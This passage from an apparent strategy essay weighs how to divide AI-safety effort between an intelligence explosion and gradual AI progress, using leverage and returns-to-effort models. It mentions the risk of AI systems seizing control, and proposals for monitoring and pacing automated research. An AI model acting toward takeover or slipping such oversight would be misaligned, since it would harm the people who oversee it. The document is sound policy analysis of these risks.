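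If experts had given three times as much probability as superforecasters to what actually happened, someone who had trusted the two groups equally should now give the experts three times the weight. In METR's pilot, this would raise the combined forecast of a threefold speed-up from 14 percent to 17 percent. That three-point change from the experts' better record is smaller than the ten points by which the superforecasters' own median rose once they assumed that AI could do month-long research projects.

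Christiano's forecast will resolve within a year, but one outcome would be much stronger evidence than the other. He gives superintelligence a one in three chance of arriving by November 2027, while a sceptic might give it 5 percent. Assuming nothing slows development, the odds that Christiano was the better forecaster would rise almost sevenfold if it arrived by then. They would fall by only about 30 percent if it didn't, because both forecasters considered that outcome more likely.

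## When should a less likely scenario come first?

The evidence so far makes gradual acceleration somewhat more likely than an explosion, but a planner deciding which to prepare for first also has to weigh each scenario's leverage. Leverage is how much good a unit of effort does if that scenario happens.

### The break-even rule

Suppose an intelligence explosion has a 20 percent chance and gradual progress, meaning any future without an explosion, has an 80 percent chance. A researcher can spend a year on a project that helps only in an explosion or on one that helps only in a gradual future. If the explosion project would do *E* units of good in an explosion and the gradual project would do *G* units in a gradual future, their expected values are 0.2 × *E* and 0.8 × *G*. The explosion project should come first only if *E* is more than four times *G*. For any probability *p* of an explosion,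 *E* must be more than (1 − *p*)/*p* times *G*, where (1 − *p*)/*p* is the odds against an explosion.

| Probability of an explosion | How many times more good the work must do there |
|---|---|
| 2% | 49 |
| 10% | 9 |
| 20% | 4 |
| 33% | 2 |
| 50% | 1 |

The 2 percent row matches the invented chance of foom in the first section, so a project that helps only against foom needs very high leverage. The 33 percent row matches the result of the worked update on METR's findings. That update halved the leverage that explosion projects need, from four times to two, even though gradual acceleration remained more likely.

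The rule applies only to the first unit of effort. Later units usually do less good because people start with the best projects, so dividing a whole budget requires a further calculation.

### Why early safety work may count for more in a fast takeoff

Preparing for a sudden intelligence explosion might deserve priority even if one is less likely, because few other people would have time to help. Cotton-Barratt and Ord made this case in a post for the Global Priorities Project. They argued that safety researchers should generally focus on fast takeoffs, which last months, weeks or days, rather than slow ones, which last years or decades. They did not claim that fast takeoffs were more likely.

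In a slow takeoff, researchers could study systems much like the dangerous ones, which might make their work several times as valuable. Concern would also spread through society, and support for AI safety might grow to match support for work on climate change. Cotton-Barratt and Ord thought this could bring hundreds of times as much safety work as people had done before. Today's research would be a tiny part of that total, but in a fast takeoff it might be a large part of all the safety work ever done.

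In a simple model, the chance of success rises with the logarithm of total work, so each extra unit does less good the more work there already is. If people do 100 units of work before and during a fast takeoff and 10,000 in a slow one, an extra unit today does about 100 times as much good in the fast one. That is far above both the fourfold threshold and the factor of 49 that foom requires. But if a slow takeoff brings only five times as much work, the extra unit does only about five times as much good in the fast one, which is just above the fourfold threshold and far below 49.

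The gap is probably narrower now than when Cotton-Barratt and Ord wrote. According to *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026), two thirds of Americans already think AI is moving too fast, so an explosion next year would not take the public entirely by surprise. A slow takeoff might also bring less help than Cotton-Barratt and Ord expected if people ignore the warnings.

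One reader asked whether the argument depends on how hard the safety problem is. If safety work has no benefit until a huge amount of it is done, an extra year of research might achieve nothing in a fast takeoff but decide the outcome in a slow one. The reply under the post was that this calls for only a modest adjustment, because nobody has robust arguments about how hard the problem will be. That is reasonable for a funder choosing among research projects, but the hundredfold ratio still looks more like an upper limit than a typical value.

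### Why strategy should not assume an explosion

Cotton-Barratt and Ord argued that a researcher choosing a technical problem can sensibly act as if the takeoff will be fast, because early technical work matters most in that scenario. They warned that people making strategic decisions should not do the same, because their decisions may change how likely a fast takeoff is.

Suppose an explosion has a 20 percent chance of happening, and the chance of a good outcome is 50 percent in an explosion and 80 percent in a gradual future. A research project that raises the chance of a good outcome in an explosion from 50 to 52 percent adds 0.4 percentage points to the overall chance of a good outcome. A policy that cuts the chance of an explosion from 20 to 15 percent adds 1.5 points, nearly four times as much. Someone who assumed an explosion was certain would conclude that the project adds 2 points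 and the policy adds none.

Their own example was neuromorphic AI, which imitates the structure of the brain. Such a system would be hard to understand, which would make it a bad kind to have in a fast takeoff. But an AI that is hard to understand may also be worse at redesigning itself, which would make a fast takeoff less likely. They concluded that people should perhaps prefer neuromorphic AI. They also worried that warnings about self-improving AI could encourage someone to build it.

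Planners also can't adjust the speed of a takeoff at will. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* examines "overhangs", reserves of unused potential such as chips that better software could suddenly put to use. It argues that nobody can shrink every overhang at once, only trade one for another. In its model, bringing advanced AI forward by investing more would probably make the takeoff faster, so a policy that aims for a gentle takeoff could have the opposite effect.

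### Early dates and fast takeoffs

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, a rough research note published in January 2026, compares the leverage of worlds in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. Forethought calls these short, medium and long timelines.

If an AI takeoff comes early, it is also more likely to be fast. If each improvement in AI takes little effort, advanced AI will arrive sooner and improve faster afterwards. The order of automation also contributes, because developers will probably automate software research before chip design and production, which have slower feedback loops.

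Short timelines and an intelligence explosion are distinct. Suppose, for illustration, that full automation of AI research has a 30 percent chance of arriving by the end of 2027, a 40 percent chance of arriving between then and 2035, and a 30 percent chance of coming later or never. Suppose also that the chance of an explosion is 40 percent in the first case, 20 percent in the second and 10 percent in the third. The total chance of an explosion is then 12 + 8 + 3, or 23 percent. In this example, automation by the end of 2027 usually doesn't lead to an explosion, and almost half of the total chance of an explosion comes from the other two cases.

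A planner needs to know both the date and the speed of a takeoff, because the date determines how long preparations can take and the speed determines how much people can still do once the takeoff has begun. An abrupt explosion in 2045 would leave time to train a generation of specialists first, whereas a slow takeoff that started next year would not. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* reconstructs the case, which it attributes to OpenAI's Sam Altman, for preferring a slow takeoff that starts soon.

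### Two kinds of impact

Forethought treats the value of the long-term future as the chance of avoiding an AI takeover multiplied by how good the future would be without one. *Takeover impact* comes from reducing the risk that AI systems seize control, and it is worth more when the future without a takeover would be good. *Trajectory impact* comes from improving a future in which people keep control, for instance by preventing coups that use AI, and it is worth more when a takeover is unlikely.

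Most arguments for concentrating on short timelines consider only how much risk people could remove. Forethought also estimated how valuable a future without AI takeover would be. Two contributors, Mia and Will, each guessed the chance of meeting four conditions: avoiding extreme concentration of power, avoiding other catastrophes such as engineered pandemics, giving influence to enough people with good values, and avoiding failures of moral reflection and bargaining. Multiplying each person's four guesses gives their estimate of that future's value, on a scale where 1 is close to the best possible.

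| Contributor | Short (2027) | Medium (2035) | Long (2045) | Medium divided by short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mia | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 1.29 |
| Will | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 | 1.54 |

Forethought therefore puts the value of the future 30 to 50 percent higher on medium timelines than on short ones. Mia's and Will's estimates of that value differ by a factor of almost five, but only the ratio between timelines matters for this comparison.

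Short timelines score worse mainly because a sudden takeoff makes it easier for a few people to seize power. If the United States leads, Mia puts the risk of a coup there at 22 percent on short timelines and 10 percent on medium ones. Long timelines score worse mainly because China becomes more likely to lead, and both contributors think extreme concentration of power is more likely if it does.

These figures are guesses, and Forethought admits that it could have ranked short timelines first if it had done the exercise on another day. Mia's four inputs for 2045 multiply to about 0.16, not the 0.14 that Forethought reports. The point that reducing risk matters more when there is more to save is a more lasting contribution than the figures.

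### Why workers and funders reach different answers

By Forethought's ratios, someone who could cut the risk of takeover by one percentage point on medium timelines would have more leverage on short timelines only if they could cut it by more than about 1.3 to 1.5 points there. These ratios don't account for how likely each timeline is. If medium timelines were twice as likely as short ones, the required reduction would double to about 2.6 to 3.1 points.

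Forethought thinks experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately may well clear the lower bar. If timelines are short, a shortage of such people will probably be the main limit, and fewer governments and charities will have joined the effort.

Money is harder to use quickly. Forethought doubts that projects could absorb tens of billions of dollars well before the end of 2027, since new organisations have to hire and train people first. Waiting also lets resources grow. The effective altruism community, which funds much of this work, has grown by 10 to 25 percent a year, and eight years at those rates would multiply its resources by about two to six. A slower takeoff might also add a long period when funders could pay for AI systems to do safety research under human control. Forethought therefore suggests funders focus on dates closer to 2035, and people working on trajectory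 impact focus on 2045, because the chance of surviving to benefit from the improvement is higher.

The note is almost a year old, and many forecasters have since moved their dates earlier, which strengthens the case for preparing for 2027. But only about a year remains before then, so a three-year project can now do far less good if timelines are short. The division of labour between workers and funders has probably become sharper.

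### Is there anything to be done about an explosion?

All these arguments assume that work done now could affect how an explosion turns out. The economics writer Noah Smith questioned this in a November 2026 post on his blog Noahpinion. He argued that if some level of ability is enough to start an explosion, AI will reach it. Halving the pace of progress would only delay the explosion, for example from 2028 to 2030 or from 2032 to 2037. Preventing it would take a complete halt to AI progress, which he thinks competition among countries and companies rules out. He also expects alignment research to fall behind immediately, leaving the superintelligent AI to decide on its own alignment.

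Smith thinks that work aimed at an explosion has almost no leverage. If so, under the break-even rule, even a high probability would not justify it. He adds that even at its present pace, AI will become superhuman in most fields within a fairly small number of years, which raises the stakes of a future without an explosion.

His calculation covers slowing AI before an explosion starts, but several proposals would slow the explosion itself. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider limiting how far capabilities may rise in a given period, requiring robust monitoring before companies expand automated research, and arranging with data centres to pause certain research workloads. Suppose automated research would otherwise make three years of progress in one. A limit that halved this pace would spread the same progress over two years without halting AI, and that would be too slow to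 count as an explosion by the definitions used here.

Officials could enforce such a limit only if they knew that research had sped up, so the limit depends on the company reports that Chan and colleagues want. They also suggest placing independent auditors inside some companies. They argue that governments must prepare all these measures in advance because an explosion would move faster than ordinary lawmaking.

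The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, proposes deciding in advance which kinds of automated research are dangerous and at what threshold. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move chips and staff towards safety research, defences or wider use of existing AI. IFP calls this "pacing" and says AI could still improve much faster than it does today. It does not argue that current levels of automation justify pacing.

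A few extra years could also be more useful than Smith allows. In his August 2026 introduction to *Fist and Khan's Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, he said there was a substantial chance that AI-designed viruses would kill most people within a decade or two, and that slowing AI could conceivably give people time to take precautions. Chan and colleagues point out that a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture vaccines and deliver them to each patient. Two more years of building vaccine factories would be useful even if the explosion still happened.

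### Can anyone slow down alone?

Smith's point about competition is harder to answer. Rodriguez writes that OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks in 2026 after finding that its Astra model was extremely good at hacking. But OpenAI's safety framework lets it relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A company that waits risks losing customers, investors and staff.

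In July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated research. Zvi stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they wanted the option to slow down later, not an immediate slowdown. The signatories said pressure from competing companies and countries kept anyone from slowing down alone.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that the United States has more room to slow down than people assume. It estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and methods. If American companies held back new models for an extra six months, their Chinese rivals would have to wait longer to copy them. Restricting American companies' computing power would shrink the lead but probably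 not eliminate it. This makes a modest slowdown by one country more plausible, but not a long one.

Paul Christiano wants to go further than pacing. As Zvi reports, he favours pausing progress on frontier algorithms until security and alignment are ready. He warns that a pause could fail if rivals stole the systems or the techniques behind them, so better security has to come first. The AI Futures Project has proposed that the United States and China pause frontier research together for a couple of years. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* likens this plan to a fairy tale because it needs world leaders to set aside politics and greed.

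These replies show that early work could have some effect on an explosion, but not that it would do four times as much good there as in a gradual future, the ratio the rule requires at 20 percent odds. The case for actions that help only in an explosion still depends heavily on how few other people would be working on the problem.

### What can wait for better AI?

Another argument for doing little now is that superintelligent AI will either escape human control, in which case nothing else matters, or obey people and solve the remaining problems. Only alignment would then need early work. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) accepts this argument for some tasks. For example, searching for new drugs now is less worthwhile if AI will soon do it far better, and there is little point in preparing for nanotechnology that would come late in an explosion.

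Other opportunities close before such AI exists. People could use partly advanced AI to seize a government or a company, and a more capable system that they later controlled would not restore the balance of power. New institutions and treaties take years to negotiate, and whoever is in office when an explosion begins will probably still be there when it ends, since it may last less than one term. Early rules can also persist. The last significant agreement about outer space has stood nearly unchanged for almost sixty years, and countries are likely to make major new ones by around 2027.

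Some bargains are possible only while nobody knows who will win. Suppose the United States and China each think they have some chance of controlling everything after an intelligence explosion. Either might prefer a guaranteed 20 percent of the world's power and resources to a 20 percent chance of all of it, so both have a reason to promise now to share, but the winner would no longer have that reason afterward.

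Early work can also help people benefit from AI sooner. Governments could remove purchasing rules that would keep officials from using advanced systems during a crisis, or collect the data needed to train systems for defensive work. In an intelligence explosion, gaining even a few months could matter a great deal.

### Sorting the actions

Few actions help in exactly one kind of future, but many depend mainly on one.

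| Where the action helps | Action | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Only, or almost only, in an explosion | Limits on how far AI may improve in a set period | Slower progress would rarely reach them |
| | Procedures for pausing automated research at data centres within hours or days | Ordinary enforcement would have time to work otherwise |
| | Pledges between rival countries to share the gains | They matter most if one side could pull far ahead |
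| Only, or almost only, in gradual trajectories | Saving money to employ AI systems as safety researchers over several years | An explosion would leave little time to use them |
| | Revising rules industry by industry after watching AI at work | Regulators need years of experience |
| | Retraining workers as their jobs change | Courses take longer than an explosion would |
| In both | Company reports on automated research, unreleased models and incidents | Officials need the facts at any speed |
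| | Protecting AI models from theft | Thieves would spread dangerous systems either way |
| | Defences against engineered viruses and cyberattacks | AI at today's level already adds to both dangers |
| | Making safe AI cheaper to build | One careless leader or many competing firms might otherwise skip the safeguards |

Recruiting students, supporting candidates for junior political offices and building a safety community in China take many years to produce results. Forethought lists them as strategies for longer timelines, and they could help with either an explosion or a gradual takeoff if it came late enough.

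One of IFP's tests for its 23 recommendations is that each should cost little or bring clear benefits even if the risks of automated research prove unlikely. For example, it wants Congress to give the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation at least $84 million a year, because officials who can test AI systems would be useful even without an intelligence explosion. Some of its other proposals, such as tighter controls on chip exports, depend on a particular view of competition with China and less clearly meet this test.

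Acting early can have other drawbacks. *Hyperdimensional's On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* argued in February 2026 that both a step up in the pace of progress and an intelligence explosion were realistic possibilities. It still opposed imposing safety standards at that point because policymakers seemed unlikely to design them well. This objection applies less to reporting rules than to limits on research, though reporting rules can also require the wrong information.

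Zvi argues in *Quickly, There's No Time* that a plan is not good if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it assumes everything happens in 2027 and has no fallback.

An action that helps in both futures can be a better choice than actions that help more in one future but not at all in the other. Suppose a pause procedure would do 5 units of good in an explosion and none in a gradual future, a retraining scheme would do 1.2 units in a gradual future and none in an explosion, and a reporting rule would do 2 units in an explosion and 1 in a gradual future. With a 20 percent chance of an explosion, their expected values are 1.0, 0.96 and 1.2, so the reporting rule comes first even though another action does more good in each future. With these invented figures, the reporting rule comes first if the chance of an explosion is between about 9 and 25 percent. The retraining scheme comes first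 below that range, and the pause procedure comes first above it.

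## How should effort be divided once the odds are estimated?

The break-even rule determines which scenario should get the first unit of effort, but most budgets are large enough to divide among scenarios. The best division depends on each scenario's probability and leverage, and on how quickly the value of extra work on it declines.

### Hanson's unfashionable scenario

Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em* explores *brain emulation*, which means scanning a human brain in detail and running it as software. People told him he was studying the wrong scenario because ordinary AI would arrive first. In *Idea Talkers Clump*, Hanson replied that ordinary AI was getting at least 100 times as much attention as emulation, and that he very much doubted it was 100 times as likely to come first. He offered to pay $100 if ordinary AI came first in exchange for $1,000 if emulation did, a bet that favoured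 him if emulation had more than a 1 in 11 chance. Ordinary AI now looks almost certain to come first, but that doesn't show that 100 to 1 was a sensible division of attention at the time.

Hanson's other reason was that the first people to study a scenario can make the easiest discoveries. He granted that some topics need a critical mass of researchers before any of the work is useful, but he had seen sharply diminishing returns even while writing his own book. He concluded that effort should be spread across scenarios more evenly than probability is, so that if emulation were only 1 percent as likely as ordinary AI, far more than 1 percent of thinkers should study it.

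He withdrew that conclusion in a note added to the post. Owen Cotton-Barratt had reminded him that if value grows with the logarithm of effort, it is best to divide effort exactly in proportion to probability.

### Deriving the best split

Anders Sandberg, who studies the long-term future, tested Hanson's intuition with a simple model in *How much should we spread out across future scenarios*. A planner divides a fixed budget among several scenarios, exactly one of which will happen. The payoff is the square root of the share spent on that scenario, so spending a quarter of the budget on it yields half the payoff of spending all of it.

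Sandberg treated all scenarios as equally important. To allow for differences, multiply each payoff by the scenario's leverage, *L*. With two scenarios of probability *p*₁ and *p*₂, and shares *a*₁ and *a*₂ of the budget,

*expected payoff = p₁ × L₁ × √a₁ + p₂ × L₂ × √a₂*

At the best split, the next unit of effort is worth the same in both scenarios. Under square-root returns, that unit is worth *p* × *L* ÷ (2√*a*), where *p* is the scenario's probability, *L* is the leverage and *a* is the effort assigned to it. The two values are equal when √*a*₁ ÷ √*a*₂ equals *p*₁*L*₁ ÷ *p*₂*L*₂. Squaring both sides shows that effort should be proportional to (*p* × *L*)².

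If the payoff is instead the logarithm of effort *a*, the next unit of effort is worth *p* × *L* ÷ *a*, so effort should be proportional to probability times leverage.

Suppose an explosion has a 20 percent chance and a gradual future has an 80 percent chance. If leverage is equal, the products of probability and leverage are in a ratio of 1 to 4. With logarithmic returns, the explosion gets 20 percent of the budget and the gradual future gets 80 percent. With square-root returns, the ratio becomes 1 to 16, so the explosion gets about 6 percent and the gradual future about 94 percent.

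If the explosion has five times the leverage, the products of probability and leverage are 1.0 for the explosion and 0.8 for the gradual future. The split is then about 56 to 44 under logarithmic returns and 61 to 39 under square-root returns. The explosion gets the first unit of effort because its leverage is just above the fourfold break-even threshold. The gradual future still gets a large part of the budget because each additional unit of work on the explosion adds less.

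### Why the split is so uneven

Sandberg remarked that his result did not fit Hanson's intuitions or his own. Early work on a neglected scenario does achieve more, but only if that scenario happens. Under square-root returns, effort has to grow fourfold before the value of the next unit halves, so offsetting a fourfold difference in probability takes a sixteenfold difference in effort. Under logarithmic returns, doubling the effort halves the value of the next unit.

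On Hanson's own numbers, ordinary AI got 100 times as much attention as emulation. If it was ten times as likely and had the same leverage, logarithmic returns would justify only ten times as much attention. Square-root returns would justify 100 times as much, so his critics' neglect of emulation would have been about right.

Both curves belong to a family that *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility* describes with one number, η (eta). The value of the next unit of effort is inversely proportional to total effort raised to the power η, which is 0.5 for the square root and 1 for the logarithm. The best split is proportional to (*p* × *L*)^(1/η). The charitable funder Open Philanthropy has used an η of 0.375 for GiveWell, which recommends global health charities. At that value, if an explosion has 20 percent odds, gradual progress has 80 percent and leverage is equal, the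 explosion would get about 2 percent of the budget. Hanson's original claim, that effort should be more even than probability, requires an η above 1. If η is 2, the explosion would get one third of the budget at the same odds and leverage.

### Which curve fits research?

Cotton-Barratt argues for a "law of logarithmic returns" in fields with many separate problems of widely varying difficulty. Researchers solve the easy problems first, and each further step of equal size requires multiplying resources by the same factor. One sign of this is that the number of new drugs approved in the United States has grown roughly linearly while spending on drug research grew exponentially. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Defining returns functions and funding gaps* also calls logarithmic returns a good approximation for research.

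The law is less reliable in new fields. Cotton-Barratt cites Roland Wagner-Döbler's finding that the number of first-rate contributors grows with the logarithm of the total number of contributors in mature fields, but with the square root of that total in young ones. Cotton-Barratt was unsure how well a count of good researchers measures progress. Still, the finding suggests that concentrating effort may bring better returns in a new subject, such as how to pause automated research within hours, than in an established one.

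The logarithm also breaks down when no one has worked on a scenario, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Taken literally, it implies that leaving any possible scenario unstudied is infinitely bad, however improbable the scenario. It only makes sense for scenarios that people have already done some work on.

The table applies both curves to the five trajectories. The probabilities come from the worked update on METR's findings. Leverage is stakes multiplied by influence, with both values taken from the earlier example in which foom's odds fall. All of these inputs are invented.

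| Trajectory | Probability | Leverage | Share of effort, logarithmic | Share of effort, square root |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local explosion (foom) | 3% | 10 | 6% | 1% |
| Broad software explosion | 30% | 8 | 49% | 56% |
| Gradual acceleration | 53% | 4 | 43% | 43% |
| Steady progress | 10% | 1 | 2% | Under 1% |
| Stall | 3% | 0 | 0% | 0% |

Foom gets little effort despite having the highest leverage. A broad software explosion gets the most, although gradual acceleration is more likely. The logarithmic column resembles Hanson's 2019 advice, but it multiplies by the full leverage, whereas he wanted only a modest adjustment.

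The model assumes that each unit of effort helps in only one scenario. Work that helps in several, such as protecting AI models from theft, should be funded before the remaining effort is divided. Very small shares can also be impractical. Six percent of one researcher's year is about three weeks, probably too little to learn an unfamiliar subject. A community can reach a 6 to 94 split more easily if a few people specialise.

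### What a newcomer should do

These splits describe how to divide everyone's combined effort. A newcomer can't change where others have put theirs, so they should add to whichever scenario has too little.

Suppose others have spent 98 units of money on a gradual future and 2 on an explosion, the odds are 80 and 20 percent, and leverage is equal. Under logarithmic returns, the next unit is worth 0.2 ÷ 2, or 0.1, on the explosion and 0.8 ÷ 98, or about 0.008, on the gradual future. A newcomer with 10 units should spend all of them on the explosion, even though it is only a quarter as likely. Splitting the money would make sense only after the newcomer had spent 22.5 units there. Under square-root returns, the next unit is worth only 1.75 times as much on the explosion as on the gradual future, so the newcomer should spend about 4.5 of the 10 units on the explosion and the rest on the gradual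 future.

In Hanson's case, the odds favour ordinary AI over emulation by 10 to 1, and ordinary AI gets 100 times as much attention. If returns to effort were logarithmic, one more hour on emulation would be worth ten times as much as one more hour on ordinary AI. If returns grew with the square root of effort, the two hours would be worth the same. His defence therefore depends as much on how quickly returns diminish as on the odds.

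Effort that others will spend later counts too. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, compared safety work for AI that would arrive within twenty years with work for AI that would arrive in the five decades after that. In his model, with logarithmic returns, the relative value of a unit of work is the product of three ratios:

- how likely early AI is compared with late AI
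- how useful present-day work would be for early AI compared with late AI, since people understand the near future better
- how much work people will have done in total by the time late AI arrives, compared with the total for early AI

He collected estimates from colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The median values were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to 3.3. By these estimates, work aimed at early AI was about three times as valuable, although early AI was less than a quarter as likely.

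Cotton-Barratt then tried the opposite assumption, that work attracts more work, so that adding 1 percent to a field today leaves it permanently 1 percent larger. The value of extra work then depends on how much people have already done on each problem. The median estimate was that they had done three times as much on late AI, and 0.22 × 3 is 0.66, which makes work on late AI about one and a half times as valuable. He thought the truth lay between the two models.

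His colleagues also disagreed widely. Multiplying the lowest estimates of all three ratios gives 0.12, and multiplying the highest gives about 150. No one person necessarily gave all the lowest or all the highest estimates, but Cotton-Barratt noted that switching from one person's estimates to another's could reverse the recommendation.

A planner who combines this reasoning with the split formula could count neglect twice. If the leverage figure already reflects how few other people would be helping, as Cotton-Barratt and Ord's does, the planner should not also subtract what others have spent. In the split formula, leverage should mean how much good the same total effort would do in each scenario.

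### How much do errors in the odds matter?

The best split changes a great deal with the probability of an explosion, as the table shows.

| Probability of an explosion | Logarithmic, equal leverage | Square root, equal leverage | Logarithmic, five times the leverage | Square root, five times the leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 1% | 36% | 24% |
| 20% | 20% | 6% | 56% | 61% |
| 33% | 33% | 20% | 71% | 86% |
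| 50% | 50% | 50% | 83% | 96% |

*Share of the budget that should go to the explosion*

If work on the explosion scenario has five times the leverage of work on gradual progress, and returns follow a square root, raising the probability of an explosion from 10 to 33 percent raises its share of the budget from about a quarter to six sevenths. Published forecasts differ by much more than this, though partly because they answer different questions. Because the formula multiplies leverage by the odds, an error in leverage has the same effect as an error of the same proportion in the odds.

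Misjudging the odds can change the split a lot but cause a much smaller loss. Suppose leverage is equal in both scenarios and the right probability of an explosion is 20 percent, but a planner acts on 40. Under square-root returns, work on the explosion scenario gets 31 percent of the budget instead of 6. The expected loss is equivalent to losing 11 percent of the budget and dividing the rest correctly. Under logarithmic returns, the figure is about 9 percent.

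For the logarithmic case, the loss follows a standard formula. If *p* is the right probability and *q* is the one the planner used, it is

*p × ln(p ÷ q) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p) ÷ (1 − q))*

Statisticians call this quantity relative entropy, and here it is 0.09. *Scoring Rules, Entropy, and Imprecise Probabilities* (Nau, Jose and Winkler, 2007) shows that it is also what a bettor with logarithmic utility gains by having better odds than the market. It stays small for moderate errors because, near the best split, the next unit of effort is worth almost the same in either scenario.

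Errors in the estimated odds waste more effort when the less likely scenario has high leverage. If an explosion has a 20 percent chance and five times the leverage of gradual progress, a planner who acts on 10 percent loses the equivalent of 14 percent of the budget under square-root returns and 8 percent under logarithmic returns. With equal leverage, the same mistake loses about 2 percent under square-root returns and 4 percent under logarithmic returns.

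These losses are averages over possible outcomes. If an explosion did occur, a planner who had given it 6 percent of the budget would get a payoff of 0.24, compared with 0.55 for one who had given it 31 percent. The second planner would look wiser afterwards, even if 6 percent had been the better choice on the evidence available beforehand.

### When the odds are mostly noise

Sandberg also asked what happens if the planner doesn't know the true probabilities. He simulated planners who divide effort in proportion to each scenario's probability raised to some power. A power of 0 splits effort evenly, a power of 1 splits it in proportion to probability, and higher powers concentrate it on the most likely scenarios.

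When the planner knows the odds exactly, the best power is 2, as the derivation implies. With two scenarios whose odds vary at random, an even split earns about 0.71 on average and the best split earns about 0.8. Favouring the likelier scenario does better than an even split three quarters of the time, but the results vary more.

When the estimates are unrelated to the true odds, splitting effort evenly is best. Concentrating it does surprisingly little harm on average, because planners who bet heavily on a few scenarios are usually wrong but occasionally have a huge success. Sandberg compares them to forecasters who win great praise for one detailed prediction after years of looking at the wrong things.

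In between, he mixed the true probabilities with noise and found that the best power was about four times the share of truth in the mixture. If the estimate is one quarter truth, effort should be roughly proportional to it. If it is half truth, the best power is about 2. The rule can't hold much beyond that point, because with perfect knowledge it would give a power of 4, and the correct power is 2.

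Pflug, Pichler and Wozabal (2012), in *The 1/N investment strategy is optimal under high model ambiguity*, reached a similar result about financial portfolios using a different method. Their investor starts with a best guess about how assets will perform, considers every possibility within some distance of that guess, and chooses the portfolio with the least bad worst case. As the distance grows, the best portfolio approaches an equal split among the assets. Pflug and colleagues do not recommend an equal split in general, though they cite studies in which more sophisticated strategies failed to beat it consistently.

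An even split is awkward for planners because it depends on how they list the scenarios. Dividing effort equally between "explosion" and "no explosion" gives an explosion half the budget. Dividing it equally among the five trajectories gives the two kinds of explosion a combined 40 percent, and separating foom by country or company would raise foom's share. Planners have no natural list to divide effort across, as investors do with assets, because anyone can add another scenario.

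People may also favour even splits for no good reason. Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, asked volunteers to divide an imaginary $100 million among projects against three possible disasters. On average, the volunteers split the money more evenly than was optimal. Choosing among AI trajectories is a different problem, because the three disasters were independent and humanity had to survive all of them, whereas only one trajectory will happen. The result is still a reason to be suspicious of an even split that merely feels prudent.

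### What are better odds worth?

Planners could spend part of the budget on improving their estimates. In Sandberg's simulation, a planner first spends some effort studying the probabilities of 100 scenarios and then divides the rest. The noise in each estimate shrinks with the square root of the effort spent on it, so halving the noise takes four times as much study.

Sandberg called the results "surprisingly inefficient". Study takes effort away from the scenarios themselves, and it can gain at most the modest difference between an even split and a well-informed one. A little study is worthwhile if information takes little effort to get, but if it takes a great deal, the planner should skip study and spread effort evenly. Because futurists face many scenarios and forecasting has strongly diminishing returns, Sandberg concluded that Hanson was right to tell them to stop concentrating on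 a few favourites. He acknowledged that the gains from study would be larger if returns to effort diminished more slowly than a square root.

In the two-scenario case, suppose a study is equally likely to lower the probability of an explosion from 20 percent to 10 or raise it to 30. If both scenarios have equal leverage, the study is worth about 2 percent of the budget under square-root returns and 3 percent under logarithmic returns. If an explosion has five times the leverage, those figures rise to 9 and 5 percent, because the probability then has more influence on where most of the money should go.

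A funder with $100 million to divide should therefore pay at most $2 million to $3 million for such a study if leverage is equal, and at most $5 million to $9 million if the explosion has five times the leverage. It should pay less if waiting for the answer would delay the rest of the work.

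## Can planners do without these probabilities?

The best division of effort depends heavily on odds that experts dispute, so some researchers think planners should stop ranking AI scenarios by likelihood and look for actions that are worth taking whichever scenario occurs. This works for a useful set of measures, such as better testing of AI systems. It works much less well when two measures conflict or compete for the same money, because planners then fall back on rough odds, often without stating them.

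### Planning as defence ministries do

Sarma and colleagues at the research organisation RAND advise governments to use forecasts to organise scenarios, and to prepare for plausible scenarios that would have large consequences and have received little preparation so far. Defence planners already work this way. They plan for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is.

Some policies, such as building technical expertise in government and developing the ability to evaluate AI systems, are worth having whether transformative AI arrives in 2030 or 2050. The case for others depends on the date. Strict near-term safety requirements are based on the assumption that advanced AI will come soon, and a wait-and-see approach to jobs on the assumption that it will come later. Sarma and colleagues want officials to acknowledge such assumptions and decide in advance which observations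 would make them reconsider.

The right trigger depends on the policy. Security measures should respond to what a system can do, because a model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous before anyone sells it. Labour policy can respond to actual job losses, although governments need years to set up retraining and insurance schemes. For AI progress as a whole, the suggested triggers are AI systems that complete software projects lasting several weeks by themselves and the automation of more than half of AI research. Anthropic's nearest measure of that automation was 26 percent in August 2026. A government that starts planning only when a trigger goes off may be too late. Sarma and colleagues concede that if AGI arrives within one to four years, events may overtake much of the preparation they recommend.

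They also reject the argument that preparing too much always does less harm than preparing too little. Heavy rules can favour large companies over small ones and discourage research, and nobody can count the research that never happens. That argument would also let anyone who points to a possible catastrophe justify almost any amount of spending.

### Why Narayanan and Kapoor distrust the numbers

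Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who expect AI to spread slowly through the economy, argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that forecasters can justify a probability in only three ways. They can count similar past events, as car insurers do, use a reliable model of how the event comes about, or ask others to trust their judgement.

Scientists can estimate how often large asteroids hit Earth because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics well enough. Human extinction caused by AI has no comparable precedents and no accepted theory, so forecasters have to rely on judgement. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent. Even after months of trying to persuade one another, the more worried experts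 and the less worried superforecasters gave estimates that differed at least a hundredfold.

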